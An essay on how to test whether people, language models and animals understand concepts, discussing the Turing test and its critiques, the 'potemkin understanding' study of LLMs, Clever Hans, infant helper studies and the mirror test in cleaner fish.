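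### Whether the table's size rescues the test

The obvious reply is that nobody could build such a machine. Block considers an estimate of its size that assumes 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, a figure he calls arbitrary, and about 100 sentences in an hour's conversation. That gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. The programmers could save space by storing just one reply to each thing the interrogator might say, but there would still be 10⁹⁰ possible sequences of six remarks by the interrogator, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 10⁸⁰).

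Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible. He was attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, reports a response from the philosophers Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot. They say that Turing never offered a definition and needed to claim only that machines that do well in the game in the actual world think. The actual world, they note, has no room for the table.

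In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber works out how much passing the test could show if Block's table could not be built. He accepts that Block is right as a matter of logic, but borrows from computer science the idea of an interactive proof, in which one party questions another until the chance of being deceived is tiny, though never zero.

Shieber compares a tester to someone throwing darts at random at a board that is partly red. If 75 of 100 darts land in the red, the red area very probably covers more than half of the board. A tester can likewise use a random sample of questions to estimate what share of all possible questions a system handles well. If a system handles only half of them well, the chance that it will do well on at least three quarters of *k* random questions is below e^(−*k*/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 questions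 and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

That formula gives an upper limit, and the exact chance for 100 questions is about 1 in 3.5 million. The chance is much higher on shorter tests. A system that can handle only half of all questions has a 31% chance of getting at least three out of four right, and a 2% chance of getting at least 15 out of 20 right.

A tester who has established a general capacity in this way can rule out the lookup table, because a table with that capacity would not fit in the universe. The system must produce its replies by some more compact method. Even a language model with trillions of parameters is far too small to be Block's machine, so if it can hold a long and unpredictable conversation, it is not doing so by looking up whole conversations.

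I think Shieber's reply rescues the test as strong evidence, though not as proof, and strong evidence is all that an employer or examiner ever had about a person. Shieber says that he has answered only Block's argument and that another argument against the test might succeed. A system could also fall somewhere between a complete table and real understanding. Block suggested a hybrid with a small number of stored conversations and a bag of tricks like those of ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and responding with a stock question. Such a hybrid might do as well as an ordinary person who is bored and only half listening.

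The dartboard calculation also assumes random throws, but human examiners don't choose questions at random. They have favourites, such as how many golf balls fit in a plane. A developer can cover that part of the board in red and leave the rest black, either by storing answers to a few thousand popular puzzles, which is easy, or by training a model on text that happens to include them, which researchers call contamination.

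McDermott's own objection to Block is that the table might be intelligent. If scientists had a working computer model of a human mind, an automatic procedure could in principle convert it into a table. Nobody would have to think up the replies, so Block could not credit the intelligence to the programmers. This weakens the toaster comparison, but it matters little to a tester, who will never meet a complete table of either kind. McDermott's more practical complaint is that many people take the example to show that programmers can always fake intelligence with clever tricks, when the only trick in it is unlimited storage.

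### The seagull test

Robert French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, worried about a machine that has the ability but fails the test, whereas Block worried about one that passes without it. French describes a Nordic island where seagulls are the only flying animals anyone knows. Two philosophers there try to define flight but fail, because a thrown pebble also moves through the air, balloons stay up for hours, and penguins have wings and feathers. They settle for a test in which they track a seagull on one radar screen and an inventor's machine on another, and they will certify that the machine flies only if they can never tell the two apart.

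The test correctly excludes bullets and soap bubbles, but helicopters, jets, bats and hummingbirds would fail it too, and perhaps so would seagulls from other regions. It detects only the way Nordic seagulls fly. French thinks the Turing test likewise detects only human intelligence.

French agrees with Turing that a machine that passed would be intelligent, and the islanders admit that failing their test proves nothing. Turing also admitted that a machine might think very differently from a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the charge of chauvinism beside the point, since Turing claimed only that a pass is good evidence. This is a fair defence of Turing, but not of a tester who treats a low score as evidence that a system lacks an ability. In the encyclopedia's own example, a machine that refuses on moral grounds to lie would fail as soon as the interrogator asked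 whether it was a machine.

French went further and predicted that only something that had experienced the world as people do could pass. He proposed questions that draw on associations people are hardly aware of, such as how good a name "Flugblogs" is for a breakfast cereal or "Flugly" for a child's teddy bear, or how they would rate dry leaves as hiding places. An interrogator could ask a group of people these questions beforehand and then see which respondent's ratings were closer to theirs. In *Peeking behind the screen* (2000), French repeated that the test was too hard for any machine that was not a physical, social and behavioural copy of a person.

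This prediction has not held up well. Turney (2002), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, showed that a computer without a body could answer a sample of French's questions using statistics on how words occur together in a large collection of web pages. Language models learn from far more text. Rapaport cites a 2025 study by Jones and Bergen for the view that these models have now passed the Turing test, although some researchers dispute this.

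The parable's point holds despite the failed prediction, because a test can still reject a system for being different rather than incapable. French also expected a humanlike rating of dry leaves to show that the respondent had lived something like a human life. Turney's result casts doubt on this, because if word statistics are enough to produce the rating, it is not evidence of such a life, even when it matches the human average.

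### Passing a test without preparation

Stuart Armstrong argued in *The flawed Turing test*, a 2013 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, that the meaning of a pass depends on what the system's makers were trying to build. He compared the tester to a school inspector who asks 14-year-olds about the French Revolution and prime numbers and hears them play Mozart. The pupils do very well. The inspector then learns that the principal had predicted the questions and that for three years the school has taught only eighteenth-century France, number theory and Mozart operas. The pupils' knowledge is real, but the inspector can infer almost nothing from it about their general education.

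Armstrong contrasts this with an AI designed to track rats across a city. If that system unexpectedly passed a Turing test, he would conclude that it was very probably intelligent, because design for the test could not explain its success. He expected the first machines that passed to be built for the test, so he thought their success would be much weaker evidence of intelligence.

Some invented numbers show how large the difference could be. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that a system has a general ability, and that any system with the ability would pass nine times out of ten. If developers have prepared the system so that it would pass half the time even without the ability, a pass raises the tester's estimate from 10% to only 17%. If an unprepared system without the ability would pass once in a thousand times, a pass raises the estimate to 99%. The tester would probably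 start with a lower estimate for a rat tracker, but a pass would raise even an estimate of 0.1% to 47%.

Language models fall somewhere between the rat tracker and the dedicated chatbot. They learn to predict human writing, so sounding like a person is close to what they are built for. Passing the imitation game is therefore weaker evidence for a language model than it would be for the rat tracker. Correctly solving a problem unlike anything in its training would be stronger evidence. Armstrong advises keeping tests varied and secret, and a commenter on his post suggests giving each system a task outside its specialty, such as calculus for a chatbot.

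### Conditions on a short test

A few answers can reveal an ability only if the questions come from a range too wide to prepare for and the developers don't know which ones to expect. The golf-ball question fails this condition because it has been famous for years. Follow-up questions can partly solve this problem. Another comment under Armstrong's post proposes asking which is heavier, a big toe or a Boeing 747, then which is heavier, a symphony or a sonnet, and finally which of those two questions was more metaphorical. A developer who had stored answers to a million questions could need up to a trillion more to cover a final question comparing any two of them. An interviewer could similarly ask which assumption in the golf-ball estimate matters most, and how the answer would change if that assumption were wrong by half.

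The tester also needs to know what the developers trained the system to do, since the same answer can be strong evidence from one system and weak evidence from another. The tester should score answers on whether they are correct or sensible, not on whether they resemble a person's. A system that adds 34,957 and 70,764 instantly and correctly should not lose marks for it. If a system fails, the tester should try asking in other ways before concluding that it lacks the ability.

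The hardest condition to check is that a system without the ability would rarely pass. Teachers know from experience how students go wrong and how they fake understanding. A keystone set, a small group of questions that no person who misunderstands a concept would answer all correctly, depends on this knowledge. Turing's examiner could assume that no student had memorised replies to every possible remark about a sonnet. A tester of a language model has to find out how that model could fake understanding, and the ways may be different for the next model.

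## Test questions that assume human misunderstandings

A teacher can check whether a pupil understands fractions by asking for 1/2 + 1/3. Pupils who don't understand often add the tops and bottoms separately and answer 2/5. The question works because the teacher has seen that mistake many times and chose numbers that expose it. A language model might misunderstand fractions in a way no pupil ever has, and the question could fail to reveal it.

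Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, state this worry as a formal condition. They argue that because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, a short exam can establish that a person understands it. This supports the quick-probe assumption, that a few good answers are a sign of many other abilities, but the assumption could fail for a machine that misunderstands concepts in ways people don't.

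### Keystone sets

For a concept such as the haiku, let X be the set of all relevant texts, including possible definitions and examples. An *interpretation* of the concept is a function f that assigns each text in X a value of 1 (valid) or 0 (not valid). The correct interpretation is f*. F_h is the set of interpretations that people hold, including f* and the wrong ones, and F_l is the set of language models' interpretations.

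A tester can't compare f with f* on every text, because X is far too large. The tester needs a *keystone set* S, which is a minimal set of texts with this property:

If f is in F_h, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

Anyone who is right about everything in S has understood the concept. "Minimal" means that this would no longer hold if any text were removed from S.

As an example of human error, the paper describes someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables instead of 5, 7 and 5. The table shows which texts this person and an invented model would each accept as haiku.

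| Text | Correct rule (f*) | Person who believes in 5-8-5 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The definition "three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A 5-7-5 poem | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A 5-8-5 poem | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A 4-7-5 poem | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the only mistake people make is thinking that a haiku has 5-8-5 syllables, the definition alone is a keystone set, because everyone who accepts it has the right rule. The model also accepts the definition and judges the next two poems correctly, but then accepts a poem whose first line is a syllable short. Even the person who believes the 5-8-5 rule correctly rejects that poem.

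Mancoridis and colleagues say a model has *potemkin understanding* if it is right about everything in a keystone set but its interpretation differs from the correct one, f*. The term comes from the Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them. Each text the model gets wrong is a *potemkin*.

Some of the paper's real cases closely resemble the table. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, correctly explained the 5-7-5 pattern of a haiku. It then gave a wrong answer when completing a haiku whose first line was a blank followed by "man", where the blank needed four syllables. It also correctly explained that an ABAB poem rhymes its first line with its third and its second with its fourth, but when it had to fill in a word to rhyme with "out", it chose "soft". Asked separately whether the two words rhyme, it correctly said they don't.

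### How alike human and model errors must be

The paper's main formal result is that keystone sets are a valid test for language models if F_l = F_h. A keystone set catches every wrong interpretation that people have, so if models have the same ones, it catches theirs too.

The condition is stronger than a tester needs, though. The test works as long as no wrong interpretation in F_l agrees with f* on all of S. It would still work if the two sets differed because models made fewer kinds of mistake than people do. It would also work if models made mistakes that no person makes, as long as the questions happened to expose them.

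Suppose a model knows the standard definition of a haiku but accepts any three-line poem as one. It would pass the definition question but fail the one about the 5-8-5 poem, even though both are perfect keystones for the people in the table. So whether a test works on models can depend on which of several equally good human tests the examiner picked.

A case of potemkin understanding shows only that one set of questions failed for one model. The tester may be able to repair the set by adding the question that exposed the error. Mancoridis and colleagues draw a broader conclusion from such a case, that "keystones are invalid tests of LLM understanding".

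How far such repairs can go depends on how broadly F_l is defined. The paper defines it as the interpretations of any possible language model. Repairing a test against all of these is hopeless, because a developer could train a model to answer almost any set of questions correctly and fail elsewhere, much as Block's imaginary machine could recite a sensible conversation. In practice, testers need to worry only about the models they might actually encounter.

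Exam scores are still meaningful. As the paper notes, a model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on other questions from the same source. The score is a doubtful guide to how well the model uses the same concept in other ways, which is usually what people care about.

### Defining a concept and using it

To find out how often that step fails, Mancoridis and colleagues chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory (the mathematics of strategic choice) and 11 psychological biases. They asked seven models to define each concept. The models were Llama-3.3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL. The researchers graded the definitions themselves and marked 211 of the 224 (94.2%) correct.

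A correct definition served as the keystone. Whenever a model supplied one, the researchers tested whether it could use the concept in three ways:

- *Classifying* meant saying whether an example was a true instance of the concept. The literary examples included poems from competitions held after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised them. Economics PhD students wrote the game theory examples.
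- *Generating* meant producing a new example under constraints, such as one about friendship that used dialogue and contained the word "gravity".
- *Editing* meant changing an example so that it became, or stopped being, an instance of the concept.

For each task, the paper reports a *potemkin rate*, which is based on the share of questions a model gets wrong after defining the concept correctly. The overall rates are 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for both generating and editing.

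The first figure is twice the classification error rate, as the models got about 27% of these questions wrong. Someone who guesses on a yes-or-no question is wrong half the time, so the researchers doubled the rate to make 1 correspond to guessing.

The paper doubles only the classification rates, not those for generating and editing. Its general description of the scaling is somewhat ambiguous, and a reader who halves all three columns will wrongly conclude that the models failed only 20% of the generating and editing tasks. But the caption to the detailed results mentions doubling only for classification, and the data supports this reading. GPT-4o's rate for generating game theory examples is 0.78, which is seven failures in nine attempts. If that rate had been doubled, the original count would have been three and a half failures, which is impossible.

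Versions of the paper also differ. The main table that Mancoridis and colleagues published in the conference proceedings gives 0.44 as the overall rate for classifying. This must be a mistake, because the rates for the seven models in the same table average 0.55, as does the breakdown in the appendix.

The next table undoes the scaling and gives plain error rates, averaged over the seven models.

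| Domain | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |
| All answers pooled | 27% | 40% | 40% |

The pooled rates average over a lot of variation. The editing figure mostly reflects game theory, which supplied 630 of the 791 edited answers. Game theory was also where the models were worst at generating examples but best at classifying them. The idea that a model either has a concept or lacks it doesn't predict this difference.

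The definition question barely distinguished the models, since nearly all of them passed it nearly every time. The other tasks separated them better. Across the seven models, the rates for classifying and generating correlate at about 0.83, although much of that correlation comes from Qwen2-VL, which was worst at both. So a test can fail to show that a model understands a concept and still help rank models, as we would expect from the positive manifold.

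### Whether people would do better

The biggest gap in the study is that no people took the tests. A potemkin is by definition a failure that someone who passed the keystone would not make, so the argument depends on how such people perform. Mancoridis and colleagues considered whether their tasks were too hard, and responded with selected examples of failures that, in their judgement, a person who understood the concept would avoid.

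That is convincing for "soft" and "out", but much less so for some of the game theory tasks. One asked for a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (outcomes where no player can do better without another doing worse), and could also require that no number appear twice. A student who understands Pareto optimality might still get this wrong. Gemini 2.0 failed all the tasks that involved generating game theory examples but classified about 82% of such examples correctly, which suggests trouble meeting several constraints at once at least as much as a missing concept.

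The questions on psychological biases have a different weakness. The researchers took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, had three psychologists judge whether each post showed a given bias, and treated the majority view as the correct answer. Expert judges found no mistakes when Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote or edited examples of these biases, yet it disagreed with the majority on 31% of the Reddit posts. It seems likelier that many of the posts were open to more than one reading than that the model couldn't recognise biases it could portray. The formal account assumes a single correct f*, which suits questions about zero-sum games better than judgements about whether a stranger's post shows "catastrophizing".

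Guesses about human performance can be very wrong. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026) re-examines a claim that models are worse than people at understanding very simple statements. It argues that the original comparison overestimated the people and underestimated the models, and that people and weaker models struggled with the same kinds of question.

Researchers could easily run a proper comparison by asking people to define the 32 concepts and giving those who succeed the same tasks. If these people misclassified 5% of the examples, most of the models' 27% error rate would reflect a real difference between models and people. If they misclassified 25%, a correct definition would not reliably show that a person understands the concept.

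There is good reason to suspect the second problem to some degree. Students memorise definitions they can't apply, which is what Turing's oral examiner was trying to detect. Plenty of people who can define a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone) would struggle to find one in a table of payoffs. The paper partly concedes this when it says that we might not trust a student who recites the quadratic formula until we have seen the student use it a few times. In its discussion of haikus, the conference version requires a definition and a few examples before crediting someone with the concept, but the main experiment still treats the definition alone as enough. If people often pass the definition question without understanding the concept, a model that does the same is behaving like a student who has only memorised the definition.

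In response, Mancoridis and colleagues simulated larger keystone sets. They counted a model as understanding a concept if it passed the keystone and then answered ten more classification questions correctly. Models that passed the keystone met this standard 19% of the time when it required only a definition, and 40% of the time when it also required four correct classifications.

The paper calls the improvement modest, though the rate has more than doubled and the standard is severe. Someone who gets each question right with 95% probability would answer ten in a row correctly only 60% of the time. Even so, a model that had defined a concept and then used it correctly four times was more likely than not to get at least one of the next ten questions wrong, so five good answers were too few for an examiner to trust it.

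A human comparison would also have to look at more than error rates, because a model that consistently wrote 5-8-5 poems would fail most of the haiku tasks even though its misunderstanding was entirely human. The formal argument is about *combinations* of answers, and researchers can't show that a combination is foreign to people without knowing which combinations people produce. The study doesn't map these for either people or models, so its best evidence that the two differ is in the individual cases. In another of these cases, GPT-4o correctly said that an uncle is the brother of a nephew's parent, then gave the wrong answer when asked whether a short family description that mentioned no nephews contained an uncle and a nephew.

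### Models that disagree with themselves

Someone who thinks a haiku has a 5-8-5 syllable pattern is wrong but consistent. They write 5-8-5 poems and will still call them haiku a week later. To test whether models' errors are consistent in this way, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models (the original seven plus OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini) for five true and five false examples of each concept. In a separate query for each example, they showed it to the model that had written it and asked whether it was a true instance.

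The overall *incoherence score* was 0.22. The researchers doubled this figure too, so the models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time. (The scores for individual models differ by about 0.01 between the two versions of the paper, which changes nothing.)

The average combines two quite different groups of models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted themselves in nearly a third of cases, and on game theory Claude did so slightly more than half the time. The other seven models averaged between 5% and 6%, and o3-mini was at 1 or 2%.

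The paper concludes that potemkins come from incoherence as well as from plain misunderstanding. That conclusion fits GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 fairly well but fits DeepSeek-R1 badly, since DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself only 2% of the time but failed 39% of the generating tasks and 52% of the editing tasks. It may have misunderstood the concepts consistently, like the 5-8-5 person, or it may have understood them and failed the harder tasks. The incoherence test can't distinguish these explanations, because it measures only whether two answers match.

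When the incoherence is real, it is also a problem for the formal account. A model that offers a poem as a haiku and later rejects the same poem has labeled one text both 1 and 0. No single function f describes that model, so the question of whether its f equals f* has no answer. A tester would do better to measure how often the model gives each answer, which requires asking the same question several times, for the same reason that an interviewer shouldn't rely on one puzzle.

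The second experiment extended this idea beyond the 32 concepts, using MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions on many school and professional subjects. If a model answered an MMLU question correctly, the researchers had it write and answer five related questions. They then had the same model grade each answer. Because a model might simply approve everything, they also had it insert a subtle error into each answer and grade the altered version. Any grade other than "correct" for the original or "incorrect" for the altered version counted as a potemkin.

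In one of the paper's examples, a Claude model knew that two people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people, where one person's father's grandfather was the brother of the other person's mother's grandfather, and answered that they were third cousins. When it graded this answer, it marked it wrong, but the answer was correct because the two people share great-great-grandparents.

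The overall rate was 0.62, but this figure is again doubled. The models' grades were wrong by this standard 31% of the time, ranging from 18% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 43% for Gemini 2.0.

Mancoridis and colleagues describe the rate as a lower bound. If a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade is mistaken. If it approves a wrong answer, it has made two mistakes and the procedure counts neither. This is a sound lower bound on how often a model makes some mistake, but not every mistake is a misunderstanding. An arithmetic slip would count, and so would failing to spot a deliberately subtle error, which human proofreaders often do. The instructions also told the grader to pass an answer only if everything in it, including the reasoning, was completely correct, which may have led models to reject good answers over minor flaws. The bound applies only to the 31%, so the 0.62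 does not mean that models misunderstood at least 62% of anything.

Models that did badly on incoherence did not tend to do badly on self-grading, although they should have if both measured how muddled a model's concepts are. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the second most incoherent of the nine models but had the best self-grading rate, while o3-mini was the least incoherent and got a third of its grades wrong. Across all nine, the two scores correlate at about −0.5. With so few models, this could easily be chance, but it gives no support to the idea that the two procedures measure the same thing.

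### What newer models do

All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and nobody appears to have published a rerun of either experiment on 2026 models. The newer models are far more capable, so the old error rates probably overstate how often a current model can define a concept but not use it. Three studies from the second half of 2026 address related questions.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) is the closest study to the incoherence test. It compares how well models judge whether an answer is acceptable with how well they list all the acceptable answers. On one simple type of problem, GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Opus scored between 0.93 and 0.96 as judges, but their listing scores were lower by 0.26 and 0.08 respectively. The gap on numerical problems was only 0.04 for GPT-5.1 and 0.14 for Opus, while both models had a large gap on computer code. The researchers had switched off the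 models' step-by-step reasoning, so these gaps may be wider than a user would see. People also find it easier to recognise a good answer than to think of every good answer. The study is therefore good evidence that what a model produces can still differ from what it accepts, but not that this mismatch is unlike the one found in people.

*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) bears on whether definitions make good keystones. It tested language models, including two that reason step by step before answering, on correct and falsified definitions of technical terms. No model found the fault in 69 of the falsified definitions, 62 of which had a structural change, such as a missing phrase. One described a standby part that takes over when a failure occurs, but omitted that the failure must be in the primary part. A busy engineer might miss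 that too, but the result suggests that the original experiment could be improved by using altered definitions, because a model can recite a standard definition it has read thousands of times, whereas finding the flaw in an altered one requires attention to what each part does.

*When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026), the newest of the three papers, supports the opposite conclusion. It tested GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and a DeepSeek model on documents that give ordinary words special meanings. In one contract, "Trademarks" means only the names on an attached list, and the question is whether a distributor must report the misuse of a similar name that isn't on it. A model answered correctly only when it had seen the definition. Accuracy reached 95% with a short explanation drafted from the document, compared with 71% with one the model wrote from what it already knew.

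These newer models mostly used the contract's definition of "Trademarks" once they had it, whereas a model with Potemkin understanding would have the right definition and still answer wrongly. Without the definition, they took the word in its usual sense, as a person who hadn't read the contract's definitions probably would too. A question written to catch a careless human reader should therefore also catch errors of this kind in a model.

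## How animals and infants are tested without assuming human minds

Researchers who study animals and babies know far less about how their subjects might go wrong than a teacher knows about students. They can't ask a horse to explain its answer, or assume that a baby who does the right thing has an adult's reasons. Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that people who test language models should borrow these researchers' methods.

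The basic method is to list the ways a subject could succeed without the ability being tested, then set up a situation in which a subject relying on one of them would behave differently from a subject with the ability. The standard example involves a horse.

### Clever Hans

In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten exhibited his horse Hans, who answered questions by tapping a hoof, in Berlin. Hans seemed to do arithmetic, read clocks, spell words from a numbered table of letters, and pick out the note that spoiled a chord. According to Pfungst's *Clever Hans* (1911), experienced educators put the horse at the level of a child of 13 or 14.

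Thirteen men, including a circus manager and a zoo director, examined Hans that September for signs of trickery. One watched von Osten's head, another his right hand, and so on, but none of them saw a signal. Hans also answered other people when his owner was away. The group announced that it had found no tricks, and no unintentional signals "of the kind which are at present familiar". Many people concluded that Hans could think, although the group had called only for further investigation.

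Oskar Pfungst, who worked at the city's Psychological Institute, ran the experiments that followed to test whether Hans worked out the answers himself or got them from the questioner. He alternated questions whose answers the questioner knew with questions whose answers nobody present knew. Hans should do much worse on the second kind if he relied on the questioner, and about equally well on both if he didn't. Pfungst alternated the two kinds so that tiredness or a bad mood could not explain a difference.

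| Task | Correct when the questioner did not know the answer | Correct when the questioner knew it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 8% of 49 | 98% of 42 |
| Finding a given word among placards | 0 of 12 | 14 of 14 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 3 of 31 | 29 of 31 |
| Counting balls | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Von Osten already excused such failures by saying that Hans noticed when questioners were ignorant, lost respect for them and played pranks. To rebut this, Pfungst had to find out what Hans was using instead of arithmetic.

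He first tested whether Hans needed to see the questioner. When large blinders hid the questioner, Hans got 2 of 35 answers right, compared with 89% when the questioner was visible. An earlier set of blinders had been too small, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether Hans had peeped round them. Counting those trials as "hidden" would have suggested that Hans was right about half the time without seeing the questioner.

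Von Osten thought that his horse Hans could hear questions that people said silently to themselves, and his own tests seemed to prove it. Hans got 19 of 20 answers wrong when von Osten blocked the supposed sound, for example with ear-muffs, and all 28 right when von Osten left a way for it to reach him. But Pfungst got correct answers even when the sound was blocked or he didn't silently ask the question. Von Osten's expectations had apparently affected the signals he gave.

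Those signals were tiny movements of the head and body. Questioners leaned forward slightly after asking a question, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they jerked their heads up a little, and he stopped. (Many retellings, including the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, say that Hans read faces. But Pfungst found that a questioner could turn his back on the horse and still get correct answers.)

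Pfungst then made the movements on purpose. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent over until he had counted 20 taps, and Hans tapped 20. He asked for the sum of 3 and 4, kept still until the fourteenth tap, and got 14. This rules out von Osten's excuse, because Pfungst knew the answer was 7 and a horse that could add had no reason to go past it.

Carl Stumpf, the psychologist in charge of the investigation, also thought that Hans's failure to show any trace of conceptual thought after four years of patient teaching supported the old view that such animals are incapable of it. This inference is much weaker than the rest of the case. Hans earned his carrots by stopping at the right tap, which he could do by watching the questioner, so the lessons gave him little reason to learn to count.

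### Infants and the helper puppet

A six-month-old can't say which of two characters is nicer, but can reach for one of them. In 2007 the psychologists Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom used reaching to test whether infants judge others by their behavior. Infants of 6 and 10 months watched a wooden circle with large plastic eyes try twice to climb a steep hill, sliding back down each time. On its third try, either a "helper" pushed it up from below or a "hinderer" pushed it down from above. After watching both scenes repeatedly, most infants reached for the helper.

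To test whether infants simply like upward movement, the researchers replaced the climber with an eyeless block that never moved by itself. If infants liked upward movement, they should still have preferred the character that pushed the block up, but they chose the two characters about equally often.

Scarf, Imuta and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, proposed a different explanation. In the original show, the climber bounced up and down at the top of the hill after the helper's push, and infants may like bouncing. The researchers tested this with new versions of the show. Infants preferred the helper when the climber bounced only at the top, and the hinderer when it bounced only at the bottom, after the hinderer's push. When it bounced in both places, they showed no preference.

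Hamlin and her colleagues replied that Scarf's shows had obscured what the climber wanted. In their own version, the climber's eyes pointed up the hill. In Scarf's, the pupils were loose and often pointed downhill, and the climber moved at the same speed in both directions, so it didn't seem to be struggling. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, then tested infants on both sets of videos and on two new ones for which the two explanations led to opposite predictions.

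| Videos | Climber's eyes fixed uphill | Climber bounces at the top | Preference expected if infants judge helping | Preference expected if infants like bouncing | Infants who chose the helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamlin's original | Yes | Yes | Helper | Helper | 20 of 24 |
| Scarf's | No | Yes | None | Helper | 9 of 24 |
| New, no bounce | Yes | No | Helper | None | 19 of 25 |
| New, loose eyes | No | Yes | None | Helper | 12 of 25 |

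The last three rows all favour Hamlin's explanation over bouncing, but they don't rule out every other explanation. In the videos where the climber's eyes were fixed, the helper always pushed it in the direction it was looking. Infants who liked to see things move in the direction they are looking would have made the same choices, even with no idea of helping. The 2007 test with an eyeless block can't exclude this, because the block wasn't looking anywhere.

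A more basic doubt is whether the preference exists outside a few studies. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the experiment with somewhat older infants and detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of 32 chose the helper. Lucca, Yuen and colleagues (2024), including Hamlin, then ran it in 37 laboratories for *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* and found no significant preference. Chance alone would produce a split as lopsided as Hamlin's original 20 of 24 only about once in 650 experiments, so something else may have influenced her result, but it did not have the same effect reliably in other laboratories.

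The null result counts heavily against this procedure but less against the idea that infants judge helpers. In 2026, *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* reported a preference for helpers using a different scene, which involved a ball, and measuring looking time instead of reaching. It suggests that looking may be the more sensitive measure because each infant reaches only once. That is plausible, but the study changed both the scene and the measure, so its result can't show which change mattered.

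### The mirror test

If infants show a preference by looking but not by reaching, their failure to reach is partly a result of how they were tested. This problem is worse for animals, whose senses and bodies differ far more from ours. In the mirror test, a researcher marks an animal's body in a place it can see only in a mirror, then watches whether it uses the reflection to find the mark and try to remove it. Many researchers have treated success as evidence of self-awareness. *The ability of teleost fishes to recognize individual faces*, a 2024 review, lists chimpanzees, dolphins, Asian elephants, magpies and house crows among the species that recognise themselves in mirrors. More cautious researchers accept the evidence only for great apes.

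An animal can fail this test for reasons that have nothing to do with self-awareness. It may have poor eyesight, identify others mainly by smell, see the mark but not care, or be unable to touch it. Putting the same coloured dot on every species' forehead would therefore not test them all fairly.

Masanori Kohda and colleagues looked for a species suited to the mark test and chose the cleaner wrasse, a small fish that eats parasites off the skin of larger fish. Their first study, *If a fish can pass the mark test* (2019), points out that the wrasse is good at spotting odd-coloured specks on skin and has a reason to react to them. It has no hands, so the researchers put a parasite-like mark on its throat, which it can scrape on the bottom of the tank.

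With this choice of mark, the fish might be reacting to a parasite without recognising itself. The researchers respond that cleaner wrasse bite parasites off other fish, so a wrasse that took its reflection for another fish should bite the mirror. They would count that as a failure.

The primatologist Frans de Waal was not persuaded. In *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness* (2019), he wrote that the fish's behaviour in front of the mirror, such as swimming upside down, was hard to interpret. He also found it hard to tell whether the fish were looking at themselves, and thought "self-inspection" was a generous term for what they did.

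Later experiments addressed some of the doubts. In *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish* (2022), Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues put a brown mark on 14 new fish. All 14 scraped their throats, but only when there was a mirror. In *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans* (2023), ten fish never scraped their throats before they were marked, or after they were marked but before they could see the mirror. Once they could see it, all ten scraped, about three times an hour on average. If they had been reacting only to the feel of the mark, they would have scraped before the mirror appeared.

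The researchers also showed the fish photographs of themselves and of strangers. Before the fish had seen a mirror, they attacked both. After passing the mark test, they were much less aggressive towards their own picture, but this could be because they had got used to a face they had seen in the mirror for days. The scraping is better evidence, because familiarity doesn't explain why a fish would scrape its own throat.

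I think these results make it likely that the fish connect the reflection with their own bodies. They don't settle whether the fish are self-aware, and de Waal prefers to treat self-awareness as a matter of degree. Someone who is sure that a small fish can't be self-aware could conclude that the mirror test doesn't measure self-awareness, but then they couldn't use it as evidence that chimpanzees are self-aware either.

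Adapting a test also has drawbacks. Researchers who keep changing the mark until a species passes may be comparing animals that took different tests. They also give themselves more chances to get a pass by accident. Rane and colleagues recommend that experiments test the researcher's theory rigorously without putting the subject at a disadvantage. They suggest that for a language model, this might mean wording the prompt carefully.

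### Transitive inference

Someone who hears that team A beat team B, and that B beat team C, will expect A to beat C. Psychologists call this *transitive inference*. Many animals seem capable of it, including primates, birds and insects, according to Popular Science's *Humans and animals can both think logically*.

In the usual experiment, an animal learns four pairs made from five arbitrary items, such as coloured shapes. It gets food for choosing A over B, B over C, C over D, and D over E. The researcher then offers a pair it has never seen. B and D make a better test than A and E, because B and D were each the right choice in one pair and the wrong choice in another. A has always brought food and E never has, so the animal could choose correctly between them from habit. With five items, B and D are the only new pair that avoids both ends of the list.

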